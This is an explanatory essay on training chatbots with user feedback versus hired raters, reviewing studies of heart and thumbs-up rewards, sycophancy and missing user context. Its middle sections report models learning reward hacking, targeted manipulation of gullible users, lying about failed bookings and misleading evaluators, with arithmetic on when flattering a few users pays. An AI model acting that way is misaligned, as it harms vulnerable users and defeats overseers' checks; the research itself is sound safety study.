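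The model being trained was a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 that could already follow instructions. For each prompt it wrote four answers, a reward model picked the best, and training made that answer more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The safety reward was used with provocations, the helpfulness reward with instructions and reasoning problems, and the reward for heart reactions with ordinary users' messages. Weights set how much each task counted. A training run took one to two days on 256 Nvidia H100 chips.

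The researchers trained three versions of the model that differed only in the weight given to heart reactions. They then randomly assigned each user to one version, and each version received at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on helpfulness | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Weight on safety | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in live heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
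| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Because hearts are so rare, the gains are based on small counts. For every million prompts, the baseline received about 1,000 hearts, the moderate version 1,097 and the aggressive version 1,280. The 95% interval for the moderate gain runs from less than 1% to almost 19%, and for the aggressive gain from about 19% to 37%. These calculations treat every prompt as independent, but one user can leave many hearts, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. A stricter analysis would very likely still show the aggressive gain, but it might not show the moderate one.

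Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. Percentages are a poor way to express it because only the gaps between Bradley–Terry scores are meaningful. If these are ordinary Bradley–Terry scores, a typical gap of 0.25 means that raters would prefer the baseline's answer to the aggressive version's about 56% of the time. For the moderate version, the figure is about 52%. These losses are real but less dramatic than 16% sounds. They are also predictions of raters' preferences by a model trained on raters' choices, so we can't tell from them whether the users who left more hearts also got less help.

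Users seem to have rewarded mostly tone. The answers became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline and ended conversations more readily.

The repeated goodbyes are the best-known result, but they can explain little of the gain. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. The aggressive version used the word in about 2 more responses per 100 than the baseline. If each of those responses earned hearts at double the usual rate, the total would rise by about 2%, but it rose by 28%. The rest of the increase must have come from less conspicuous changes. It is hard to tell how many of those were reward hacking, because a warmer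 answer to a lonely person may be a better answer, and users can reasonably give it a heart for that. Han and colleagues found the changes difficult to interpret, partly because users, rather than the researchers, had defined the reward.

Another problem was that users rarely leave a heart on a refusal, so the predictor sometimes gave low scores to correct refusals. The researchers tried to filter these cases out of the training data with a simple safety classifier, but it barely helped. They left the data mostly unfiltered and relied on the safety reward to counteract the low scores. Safety violations still rose by more than a percentage point in both versions trained on hearts. This suggests the raters' reward prevented most of the problem, but perhaps not all of it. The rise was no larger when hearts had more weight, so some of it may be noise.

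### Counting hearts only when an answer helps

Han and colleagues suggest controlling the goodbyes by optimising for hearts only where the helpfulness score is already high, though they did not test this. One version would reject answers below a set helpfulness score, then pick the remaining answer with the highest heart score. A goodbye would pass if the user was leaving, but not if the user had typed something unclear and needed a clarifying question.

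In a weighted mixture, by contrast, enough extra hearts can make up for a loss of helpfulness. Meta's experiment made this trade even easier by using separate prompts for the heart task. When the policy answered an ordinary user's message in that task, the heart predictor's score alone determined which answer won. Only what the policy had learned on other prompts and the general penalty for drifting could discourage it from adding a pointless goodbye.

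The proposal would probably reduce the crudest hacks, but because the helpfulness score comes from raters' judgments, the barrier blocks only answers that raters would recognise as unhelpful. Confident errors that fool them would pass, and rewarding hearts could then favour the most charming of these errors. A fixed barrier also gives the policy no incentive to be more helpful than the minimum. If a slightly more useful answer earned slightly fewer hearts, the policy would learn to give the less useful one. Keeping some weight on helpfulness above the barrier would fix this, but it would bring back part of the trade-off between helpfulness and hearts.

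### Using user signals only to select examples

Nie and colleagues were more cautious with Meta's AI characters. Their main reward came from annotators' preferences, and they judged predictors of user signals unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning, for four reasons.

When a model asked a clarifying question, users often waited for the concrete answer before pressing thumbs-up. The thumbs-up predictor therefore favoured long answers over questions, which may also be why Han and colleagues' models stopped asking them. Users also tended to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when people exchange thanks and compliments. Nie and colleagues connect this to the sycophancy of OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025.

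The other two reasons concern the conversation more than the answer. The ratio of positive to negative marks varied widely between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a predictor could do well from the use alone, whatever the quality of the reply. It could also use how satisfied the user had sounded in earlier turns. Neither signal unfairly favours one answer to a prompt over another, but a predictor that relies on them has learned less about which answer is better.

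They settled on a smaller role for user feedback. For each prompt taken from real traffic, a model wrote several answers, reward models ranked them, and the best one became an example for the policy to imitate if it scored high enough. Only two user signals contributed to that ranking, the predicted chance that the user would continue and the predicted chance of a thumbs-up. The policy could still learn from what users like, but it was not optimized step by step to raise the predicted chance of a thumbs-up.

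The failed release of version 12 influenced that decision. A reward model trained on user traffic scored version 12's answers above its predecessor's about 71% of the time, above the usual range of 50 to 65%. A reward model trained on internal conversations did so only 44% of the time. In a seven-day A/B test, users who engaged at all did so 2.9% less. Nie and colleagues concluded that the policy had overfitted to its reward model, and they now treat win rates above 65% as a warning. The reward models had learned mainly from annotators' preferences, so more careful labels had not prevented the problem. The A/B test revealed it because it measured how users behaved with the finished model.

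## What each source rewards the model for doing to the user

By the time a user presses thumbs-up, the answer has already affected her. For example, she may feel calmer or more certain that her brother is in the wrong, or she may have just sent him an angry message. A model can earn her approval by giving a good answer or by putting her in a mood to approve. A hired rater who reads the exchange the next day doesn't share her relief or anger.

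### How an answer can affect its own reward

Suppose a man pastes in an email to his boss and asks whether it is too harsh. The policy tells him that he has every right to be furious and should send it. If he supplies the reward, the influence runs in a single chain:

answer → his mood, beliefs and actions → his rating → reward

He feels vindicated and presses thumbs-up. If a hired rater supplies the reward after seeing only his message and the answer, there are two separate chains:

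answer → the rater's judgment → reward

answer → his mood, beliefs and actions

The answer affects him just as much as before, but the reward stays the same whether he cheers up or loses his job.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses diagrams of this kind. A policy can gain by changing something only if a chain of arrows leads from its answers, through that thing, to its reward. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes rewarding a system only for effects that don't pass through parts of the world it should leave alone, which could include a person's beliefs. This requires a causal model of how the person responds. Having someone else judge the answers is a cruder way to get a similar result.

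User feedback can also include outcomes that a hired rater can't report. If a user loses his job because of an email the model helped with, he can report that. But users probably rate most answers within a minute or two, after the answer has changed their mood but before it has had any consequences. Quick ratings therefore reward advice more for how it felt than for how it turned out, and so does a reward model trained on them.

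A company that relies on hired raters can accidentally let the user's reaction affect the reward. If the transcript continues past the answer being scored, the rater may see the user reply that nobody has ever understood him so well. The rater may reasonably take this as a sign that the answer was good and score it higher, which rewards the model for its effect on the user. Ending the transcript at the answer prevents this, but the rater then loses evidence of whether the answer helped.

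Hired raters can also reward the model for its effect on the user when they hold the conversation themselves, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did, because the model can then please them by agreeing with what they typed. Even with separate raters and short transcripts, a company may use user ratings to decide which version to release. This puts much weaker pressure on the model than training does, because the company is choosing among a few versions rather than millions of answers.

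### When flattering a few users pays

A user is gameable if a model can get positive feedback from them by harmful means. In a hypothetical example, 2% of users are gameable. Honest answers get an average approval of 0.60 from all users, while harmful flattery gets 0.90 from gameable users and 0.30 from the rest. Hired raters also give honest answers 0.60, but they give the flattery only 0.10, because they can see that it is harmful and it isn't aimed at them.

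| What the policy does | Average reward from users | Average reward from hired raters |
|---|---|---|
| Answers everyone honestly | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Flatters everyone | 0.312 | 0.100 |
| Flatters only the gameable 2% | 0.606 | 0.590 |

Being honest with everyone earns more from user feedback than flattering everyone, which nearly halves the reward. But a policy that can tell users apart earns slightly more by being honest with 98% of them and harmful to the other 2%. Its reward is 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.60 = 0.606, the highest in the users' column. This selective strategy doesn't earn the highest reward from hired raters.

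Targeting, which means flattering only gameable users, beats honesty however small the gameable group is. If the group's share of users is f, the advantage is 0.30 × f, which is always positive. People in a small group are protected because they are hard to find. If p is the probability that a particular user is gameable, given what she has written, flattering her earns 0.90p + 0.30(1 − p) on average. That exceeds the 0.60 earned by honesty only when p is above one half. With 2% of users gameable, the odds start at 49 to 1 against, so the policy needs a clue that is more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among others. If half of all users were gameable, any clue that is more common among gameable users would be enough.

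Training can pick up an average gain of only 0.006 because it adjusts the policy's answers to particular prompts, and on a gameable user's prompt the gain is 0.30. In an A/B test, the company would need about 105,000 ratings of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.600 to 0.606, and it would then mistake the rise for an improvement.

Mixing the two rewards discourages flattery if raters get enough weight. With weight w on users and 1 − w on raters, flattering a gameable user receives a reward of 0.90w + 0.10(1 − w), which beats honesty once w is above 0.625. If the flattery is subtle enough for raters to give it 0.50, it beats honesty once w is above 0.25.

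### An experiment with simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested whether ordinary training produces such strategies. They used language models in place of users, because repeatedly releasing a worsening chatbot to real people would have been expensive and possibly unethical. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been through safety training, and put it in four kinds of conversation.

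| Setting | The simulated user's situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Describes a temptation, such as gambling, drinking or theft | Encourage it |
| Booking | Wants a flight, hotel room, restaurant table or ticket, but the booking tool fails out of the user's sight | Claim success, carry on as if nothing had happened, or discourage the booking |
| Advice | Wonders whether to do something risky, such as taking up smoking or neglecting medication | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
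| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political leaning | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations. In each round of training, the model being trained answered a sample of them, and another language model, told to take the user's point of view, rated the answers from 1 to 10. Williams and colleagues treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model on both with KTO and used the updated model in the next round. They stopped when the ratings levelled off.

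Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The original model's answers outside the advice setting had been almost entirely unproblematic, and only random variation in its wording led it to try anything else. After training, it told a simulated pharmacist with a gambling habit that her plan to sell medication from her pharmacy was clever, and that she would only be borrowing. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also developed harmful behaviour.

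In those runs every user was gameable. This is least realistic for the therapy setting, so the researchers added users there who gave low ratings when the model encouraged harmful habits. Each user came with background notes, like those a chatbot with a memory feature might keep. The notes suggested that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. When only 2% of users were gameable, the model still learned to encourage harmful habits in that 2% and to treat everyone else properly. The effect showed little sign of fading when the share was even smaller.

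Those notes came close to labelling the gameable users, so the researchers tried other clues. In one test, the only difference was favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The model learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had with the notes about gullibility, possibly because the word "gullible" made a safety-trained model more careful. In another test, both groups began with identical messages, and the model had to tell them apart by how the conversation went. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

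These extra tests used equal numbers of gameable and other users, a mix in which any clue makes flattery increase the model's reward on average. They show that a clue can be arbitrary as long as it is reliable, but not that a policy could pick out one gameable user in fifty from faint hints, which is much harder by the arithmetic above.

Standard tests mostly failed to detect the change. Williams and colleagues ran a toxicity test and two sycophancy tests, which check whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question, or its opinion of a poem, when the user states a view. Scores often matched the original model's even when every user in training was gameable, and always did when 2% were. The bad behaviour did spread to unfamiliar prompts, since the model trained to give risky advice also lied about bookings, but the tests included no users like those the model had learned to exploit.

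The researchers also had one trained model write out its reasoning before it answered. The reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, so a company that looked for stated bad intentions would have found few. But when a man was tempted to use methamphetamine to get through his shifts, the reasoning included keeping him coming back as one reason to validate his beliefs. The researchers needed an extreme prompt to get reasoning this detailed, and written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at an answer.

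### Safety data and a second judge

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the damage while still training on user feedback. They first mixed ordinary safety data, including the Anthropic comparisons described earlier, into every round. Even when this made up three quarters of the training data, it did little to stop the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. It did improve scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a company relying on those tests would have underestimated the problem.

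The researchers then used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to veto conversations it rated harmful before they entered the training data. They tried a plain instruction, a longer set of principles, and a five-point scale of harm with a strict cutoff. They also tried adding the vetoed conversations to the bad examples instead of discarding them. The vetoes often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best. In the therapy and politics settings, the veto caught most of the flagrant cases, but the model could still learn harmful behavior from borderline conversations that passed.

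In the booking setting, the veto stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had gone through, but the model learned instead to manipulate users into not booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. The judge could see that the booking tool had failed and was instructed to treat hiding errors from the user as deception, but it still let many of these answers through.

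A veto is weaker than a reward from hired raters, because users' ratings still decide which of the remaining answers to reinforce. But hired raters could miss the same manipulation, since a question about the weather looks considerate in a transcript. If they score the question like an honest answer, a mixed reward would favour the question because it spares the user bad news.

Williams and colleagues expect paid annotators to be exploitable too, but less so than users, because a model generally has no information about an individual annotator unless the annotator is also the person talking to it.

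### How far the simulation carries over

All the users in these experiments were simulated, and the researchers admit that parts of the set-up were unrealistic. The booking tool always failed, and risky choices in the advice setting tended to turn out well. They argue that this matters less than it seems, because the 2% result requires only a small minority of real users to behave like the simulated ones.

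Two other features made manipulation easier to learn than it would be in most products. Every simulated conversation received a rating, whereas Meta AI's users left a heart on about one message in a thousand, so the model got full information about what worked on gameable users. The model also received no competing reward for helpfulness. But the conversations lasted only one or two turns. When the researchers tried up to ten, training became too unstable for the harm to increase much, so the experiment is not informative about manipulation that builds up slowly.

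Williams and colleagues also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm came from some of the only platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. Those platforms offer AI companions and may attract more vulnerable people, so these cases are weak evidence about the effects of the training. The experiment does show that a simple training method will produce targeted manipulation if some users' feedback can be gamed and those users are easy to recognise. It doesn't measure how often real users reward answers that harm them.

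### How real users rate answers that affirm them

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 leading models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they are in the wrong. It used only posts where the community had voted that the poster was in the wrong. On average, the models told the poster they were not in the wrong in 51% of cases.

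The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. They randomly gave each person either a version that affirmed the user's actions, about as often as commercial models do, or a version that didn't. On a seven-point scale, people who used the affirming version rated themselves about one point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the answers about half a point higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more, and were more willing to use it again.

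The answers that made people less willing to make peace also earned better ratings. Participants may have given those ratings because their view of the conflict had changed, or simply because they enjoyed being agreed with. The study can't separate these explanations, because the researchers randomised the answers but not the beliefs. A policy trained on such ratings would be rewarded for affirming people either way. But these participants rated the chatbot because researchers asked them to at the end of a study, and people who choose to press thumbs-up may differ.

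In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined ratings from ordinary use of Claude. They looked for disempowerment potential, meaning signs that a conversation could distort someone's beliefs, replace their moral judgments with the model's, or lead them to act against their own values. In the severe cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that they were victims of conspiracies, declared their partners toxic, or wrote messages that users sent to family word for word. Of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, about one in 1,300 had severe potential for distorting beliefs. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was far more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at roughly 8%.

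The ratings came from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The pattern held across subjects, so a tendency to complain more about code than about relationship advice doesn't fully explain it.

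Once users seemed to have acted on what they were told, the share of thumbs-up fell well below average if there were signs that they had gone against their own values or taken on moral judgments that weren't really theirs, but stayed above average if they had adopted a false belief. In the main sample, some people with such beliefs had ended relationships or lost money, and most still held those beliefs.

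This does not show that users generally correct their ratings once advice goes wrong, because the researchers often recognised the first group by expressions of regret, such as "I should have listened to my own intuition", and people who write that are unlikely to press thumbs-up. The researchers would not have counted someone who regretted a message but never returned to the conversation. The result about false beliefs is more telling, because a user can lower the reward for a harm she has noticed but has no reason to do so when she has been successfully deceived.

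The study also doesn't show how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. Each thumbs-up or thumbs-down applied to a whole conversation, and Anthropic warns in its summary of the research that people who leave feedback may not be typical. It also stresses that users mostly asked for what they got, with questions such as "what should I do?" or "am I wrong?". Someone who asks for help wording a difficult message and receives a good one has good reason to approve, even if the conversation counts as potentially disempowering. The high ratings therefore don't prove that users reward harm, but they do suggest that a reward based on thumbs alone would give Claude little reason to hold back.

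### Hired raters reward agreement too

A rater who isn't the user can still favor sycophantic answers, despite having no personal wish to hear that the user is right. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. They then estimated how each feature affected an answer's chance of being chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the features that raised that chance most, but no feature changed it by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen.

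The people who made these choices were hired, but they also talked to the model themselves, so the beliefs that the answers matched were usually their own. The result is therefore better evidence about people who rate their own conversations than about raters who only read someone else's.

The effect looks less consistent in later work. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) accounts for whether the user's claim was valid in the same Anthropic data, votes from Chatbot Arena and a third dataset. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often came where agreement was appropriate.

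Sharma, Tong and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to the usual arrangement for hired raters. They collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for comment. Crowdworkers who had not written the prompts chose between an answer that corrected the mistake and explained why, and one that agreed persuasively. Five of them judged each pair, without internet access. They usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognise as false.

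These workers had no opinion of their own at stake in the conversation, but they could still mistake a persuasive falsehood for the truth. Wen and colleagues later found that training on human judgments can make a model better at misleading the people who evaluate it. The workers' test was hard because the researchers had picked the most convincing of 4,096 sycophantic answers to each prompt. It also had no comparison group of people who had stated the misconceptions themselves, so it doesn't measure how much separating the roles of user and rater helped.

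Raters' mistakes can carry over into a reward model. Anthropic trained Claude 2 with a reward model that was itself trained on human judgments of helpfulness and AI judgments of harmlessness. On the hardest misconceptions, 45% of the time it gave a higher score to a persuasive answer that agreed with the user than to one that corrected the misconception and explained why. The researchers then used it to choose the best of 4,096 answers from a model told to be sycophantic. On the same misconceptions, the chosen answer was sycophantic about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always preferred truthful answers. Starting the conversation with an explicit request for truthful answers made the reward model choose sycophantic ones less often.

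In a more recent test, Sharma, McCain and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers and sampled 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then used an Anthropic reward model, trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, to select the best answer. The share of disempowering answers selected changed little as the number of answers to choose from grew. Training with such a reward model would not push a chat model towards taking over people's decisions, as training on raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might, but it would not remove the tendency either.

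An experiment by Cheng and colleagues suggests that distance from a conversation may do little to protect a judge from favoring affirming answers. In it, 804 people read about somebody else's conflict together with a single AI answer, and considered the situation from that person's point of view. Although they had no relationship to repair and nobody had flattered them, they rated the affirming answers about 9% higher in quality, the same percentage as people in a separate experiment who had discussed their own conflicts.

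This is a problem for the worked example, in which hired raters gave harmful flattery only 0.10. They would do that only if they recognised it as harmful, and distance from the user doesn't seem to guarantee that by itself. The participants in this experiment had no guidelines to mark down unearned agreement, and they were trying to see things as the user would. Hired raters can have such guidelines and judge as outsiders, so much of the protection they offer may depend on what the company tells them to value.

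## What raters do not know about the user, and what users do not know about the answer

Hired raters can learn from guidelines what to value in an answer, but not who asked the question. If a user asks "Is coffee good for you?" and the model replies with a paragraph about antioxidants and alertness, most raters would accept the answer. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) points out that the same answer would be unacceptable for users with certain health conditions. A rater can't tell from the question whether this user has one.

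A transcript often leaves out:

- the user's expertise, which decides whether a definition helps her or wastes her time
- her purpose, such as passing an exam or settling an argument
- her constraints, such as a budget, an allergy or an old version of some software
- her history, including what she has already tried
- what happened next, such as whether the code ran or the cake rose

When the user rates the answer, she knows everything on this list except, usually, the last item. But she may not know whether the answer is true, whereas a hired specialist might.

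### Comparing users' ratings with readers' ratings

Some researchers have had both kinds of judge rate the same conversations. *Online vs Offline* (Svikhnushina and Pu, 2024) started from 1,920 short conversations between crowdworkers and four empathetic chatbots. Each crowdworker had played someone with an assigned emotion and situation, then rated the chatbot. Three other workers read each conversation and answered the same questions.

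The readers' ratings correlated with the participants' ratings at only 0.32. Readers also hardly agreed with one another, scoring between 0.05 and 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Averages over many conversations correlated at 0.97, so the readers could tell a good chatbot from a bad one, but they were poor at judging which individual conversations had gone well.

Missing information can't fully explain why the human readers' ratings differed from the participants'. GPT-4 read the same transcripts and knew no more about the participants, but with detailed instructions its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.58 with the participants' ratings, against 0.32 for the human readers. Some of the disagreement must therefore have come from inattention, vague instructions or noise, even though the researchers had already rejected a quarter of the assignments. The participants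 were also acting out assigned situations, so they had little private knowledge for a reader to miss.

In *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*, Chu, Ai and colleagues (2024) spent 45 days collecting conversations in which 51 students and staff at a university asked about things they wanted to know. Another 25 people acted as the search system and looked up the answers, which produced 1,131 usable conversations. The users graded their satisfaction from 0 to 4. Groups of three outside assessors then read conversations and tried to grade them as the user would.

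When ratings were reduced to satisfied or not satisfied, the user agreed with the assessors in 91% of the conversations where all three assessors gave the same rating. When the assessors split two to one, the user agreed with the lone assessor 36% of the time, so a company that kept only the majority label would get the user's view wrong in those cases.

Chu and colleagues had the assessors reconsider their grades, look at each other's, and finally meet to discuss whole conversations. On a four-level scale, their agreement with one another rose from 0.12 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect, but the share of conversations on which they matched the user rose only from 62% to 63%. Since raters can agree with each other without matching users, the 73% agreement among OpenAI's InstructGPT raters is weak evidence that they would have agreed with the customers.

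The assessors did better at comparisons. When a user had graded two conversations differently, the assessors ranked them in the same order as the user between 71% and 79% of the time before any discussion. This is somewhat reassuring about RLHF, which mostly uses comparisons, but a reward model learns from two answers to the same prompt, and these were separate conversations.

Chu and colleagues also examined 33 conversations where the user's and the assessors' ratings were at least two grades apart. In 29 of them, the user was less satisfied than the assessors. Eight users found the answers too short to be useful, three found them too long, and two complained of slow replies, which are hard for assessors to notice when they read the conversation afterwards. The sample is small, and the "system" was a person with a search engine. Still, if raters usually overestimate users' satisfaction,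 a reward based on their judgments will reinforce answers that left the user dissatisfied.

### Giving raters the missing context

One remedy is to tell raters more about the user. Malaviya and colleagues tried this with 1,881 questions from public test sets that three language models had classified as needing more context. The models wrote up to ten follow-up questions for each one. For a request to plan five days in Switzerland, the follow-up questions covered the budget, preferred activities and travelling companions. An invented user consisted of one answer to each follow-up question.

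People recruited online compared answers from two models, with or without the invented user's details. A panel of AI judges did the same. In a further version, the two models also received the details before they wrote their answers. The results for GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, with ties left out of the table, were:

| Who received the user's details | People preferring GPT-4o / Gemini | AI judges preferring GPT-4o / Gemini |
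|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40% / 49% | 39% / 53% |
| The judges only | 41% / 51% | 54% / 46% |
| The judges and both models | 53% / 33% | 68% / 32% |

Telling only the judges about the user made the AI judges favor the other model but barely changed the human judges' preferences. The human judges switched to the other model only when the answers themselves had changed. A second pair of models showed the same pattern, and in a third pair people preferred Claude 3.5 Sonnet throughout. Each human figure comes from at most 100 questions, so small shifts mean little.

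Context about the user may not help a rater choose between two generic answers. For example, knowing that a user has high blood pressure doesn't help if both answers about coffee ignore it. A company that wants to benefit from this context has to give it to the model as well as to the rater.

People agreed with one another a little more often when they had the details, but only one of the six increases was statistically significant. Malaviya and colleagues measured agreement by how often each judgment matched the majority view of the three people who saw the question. The human judges scored 66% to 71% without the details and 71% to 76% with them. These scores are low, because three people who tossed coins between two answers would score 75%, or somewhat less if they sometimes called a tie. Both the human and AI judges did, however, mention style, length and other surface qualities less often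 in their reasons when they knew whom the answer was for.

Without such details, a model still has to pitch its answer at some kind of reader. Malaviya and colleagues had another AI rate GPT-4o's default answers for different kinds of reader, and it rated them as better suited to people with a basic grasp of the subject than to experts. An AI's ratings are weak evidence about real readers, but training on pooled judgments would tend to produce answers like these.

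### The averaging problem

Suppose that many people ask the same question. A plain answer gives 70% of them 1 unit of benefit, and a technical answer gives them nothing. The other 30% are specialists, who gain 5 units from the technical answer and nothing from the plain one. If all of them vote for the answer that helps them, the plain answer wins 70% of the comparisons. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives it a reward advantage of

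ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85

But the plain answer's average benefit is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, and the technical answer's is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. Even when every vote is honest, training on the votes teaches the policy to give everyone the plain answer, which does less than half as much good on average.

The Bradley–Terry model offers a partial defence, because it assumes that people with weak preferences sometimes vote the other way. If we use the benefits as the rewards in the formula, people who gain 1 unit from the plain answer choose it 73% of the time, and the specialists choose it less than 1% of the time. The plain answer still wins, with 51% of all votes, but its reward advantage shrinks to 0.055. Raising the specialists' gain from 5 units to 50 would change almost nothing, because they already vote for the technical answer nearly every time.

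Suppose a plain answer helps 70% of the people who ask a question, and a technical answer helps the other 30%. Hired raters who know nothing about the person asking could exaggerate this split. If every rater picks the answer that suits the more likely asker, all of them choose the plain one. User feedback doesn't solve the problem either, because if people press thumbs-up whenever an answer helps them, the plain answer still gets 70% approval and the technical one 30%.

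Siththaranjan and colleagues studied this problem as "hidden context", which is anything that affects a judgment but isn't in the reward model's input. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) credits them with showing that standard Bradley–Terry training implicitly combines people's preferences by the Borda rule, a voting method that scores each option by how many rivals it beats, averaged over the voters. With two answers, this amounts to a majority vote.

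Under this rule, adding answers can change which one wins even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose the example also includes two inferior technical answers, and every pair is compared equally often. The 70% rank the plain answer first, the good technical answer second and the inferior ones last. The specialists rank the good technical answer first and the plain answer last. The plain answer beats three rivals for 70% of voters and none for the rest, so its score is 2.1. The good technical answer beats two rivals for the 70% and three for the specialists, so it now wins with a score of 2.3. The reward therefore depends partly on what else the policy wrote while the company was collecting comparisons.

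Pitis and colleagues propose to make the context explicit, by first working out who is asking and why, and then judging the answers for that person. They show that the error in a reward gap can't be larger than the sum of two parts:

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ|

Here Δ is the true gap between two answers, a hat marks the model's estimate, c is the real context, and ĉ is the context the model infers. Suppose the user is a specialist, and the technical answer is truly better by 5. The reward model would estimate the gap at 4 if it were told she is a specialist, but it treats her as a beginner and estimates −1. Of the total error of 6, 1 comes from misjudging answers for specialists and 5 from mistaking her for a beginner. Better raters would hardly reduce this error, but information about her expertise would remove most of it.

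A policy that has information about who is asking can give each group the answer it needs. The average benefit is then 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.2, well above what either answer achieves alone. Asking the user about her background first would get the same result, but some users will find the question annoying.

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to summarise the preferences of 5,000 people from their past conversations with ChatGPT. About 60% seemed to want expert-level answers, and 24% answers that a beginner could easily follow. In a majority vote among these people, those who wanted beginner-level answers would lose out. Neither the percentages nor a vote would show how much each group would gain from getting the answers it wanted.

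### Learning from what users write back

A written reply such as "No, I said Tuesday, not Thursday" can convey far more of what a user knows than a thumbs-down does, and people write such replies without being asked. In the million conversations that Jin and colleagues analysed, about 27% of users' messages retried a request and added some feedback, while only 1% were praise. Researchers disagree about whether these replies are useful for training.

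Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, took conversations in which users had shown dissatisfaction. GPT-4o-mini wrote two new versions of each disappointing answer, one from the original request alone and the other with the user's complaint as well. Liu and colleagues then trained two small models to imitate one set or the other.

On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions with follow-ups, the models that imitated the complaint-informed answers scored higher in three of four comparisons, by up to about half a point. On WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests from real users, they scored lower in all four, by 4 to 20 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that users already state what they want in WildBench requests. A model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow precise instructions less closely.

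However, GPT-4 did the scoring in both tests. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that AI judges fail to detect the improvements that feedback brings. Without doing any training, they had models revise 1,000 answers from real conversations, with and without the user's complaint, and checked whether each revision fixed what the user had complained about. A separate AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then chose between the revisions.

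| | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B, a smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Revisions that fixed the issue without the complaint | 70% | 26% |
| Revisions that fixed the issue with the complaint | 89% | 53% |
| Cases that only the revision with the complaint fixed | 215 | 274 |
| Share of those cases in which the judge preferred the fix | 34% | 54% |

If these figures are right, a company that relied on the AI judge would discard a good part of its users' feedback. But the figures depend on the check for fixes, which was also done by an AI. A revision written with the complaint in view has an advantage when it is checked for whether it addressed the complaint, even if the complaint was mistaken. When a person reviewed a sample of 65 revisions of real answers, agreement with the check was weak, with a kappa of 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance. In some of the cases where the judge seems to have missed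 a fix, the revision probably didn't fix anything.

Before the experiment, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model remove any complaint that wouldn't improve the answer for other people with the same question. The model kept only 47.9% of the complaints. As an example of personal feedback, the researchers describe a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. Excluding such complaints makes sense when training one model for everybody, but it removes information that only the user has. The experiment therefore measures how well users spot faults in an answer rather than how much they can add about themselves.

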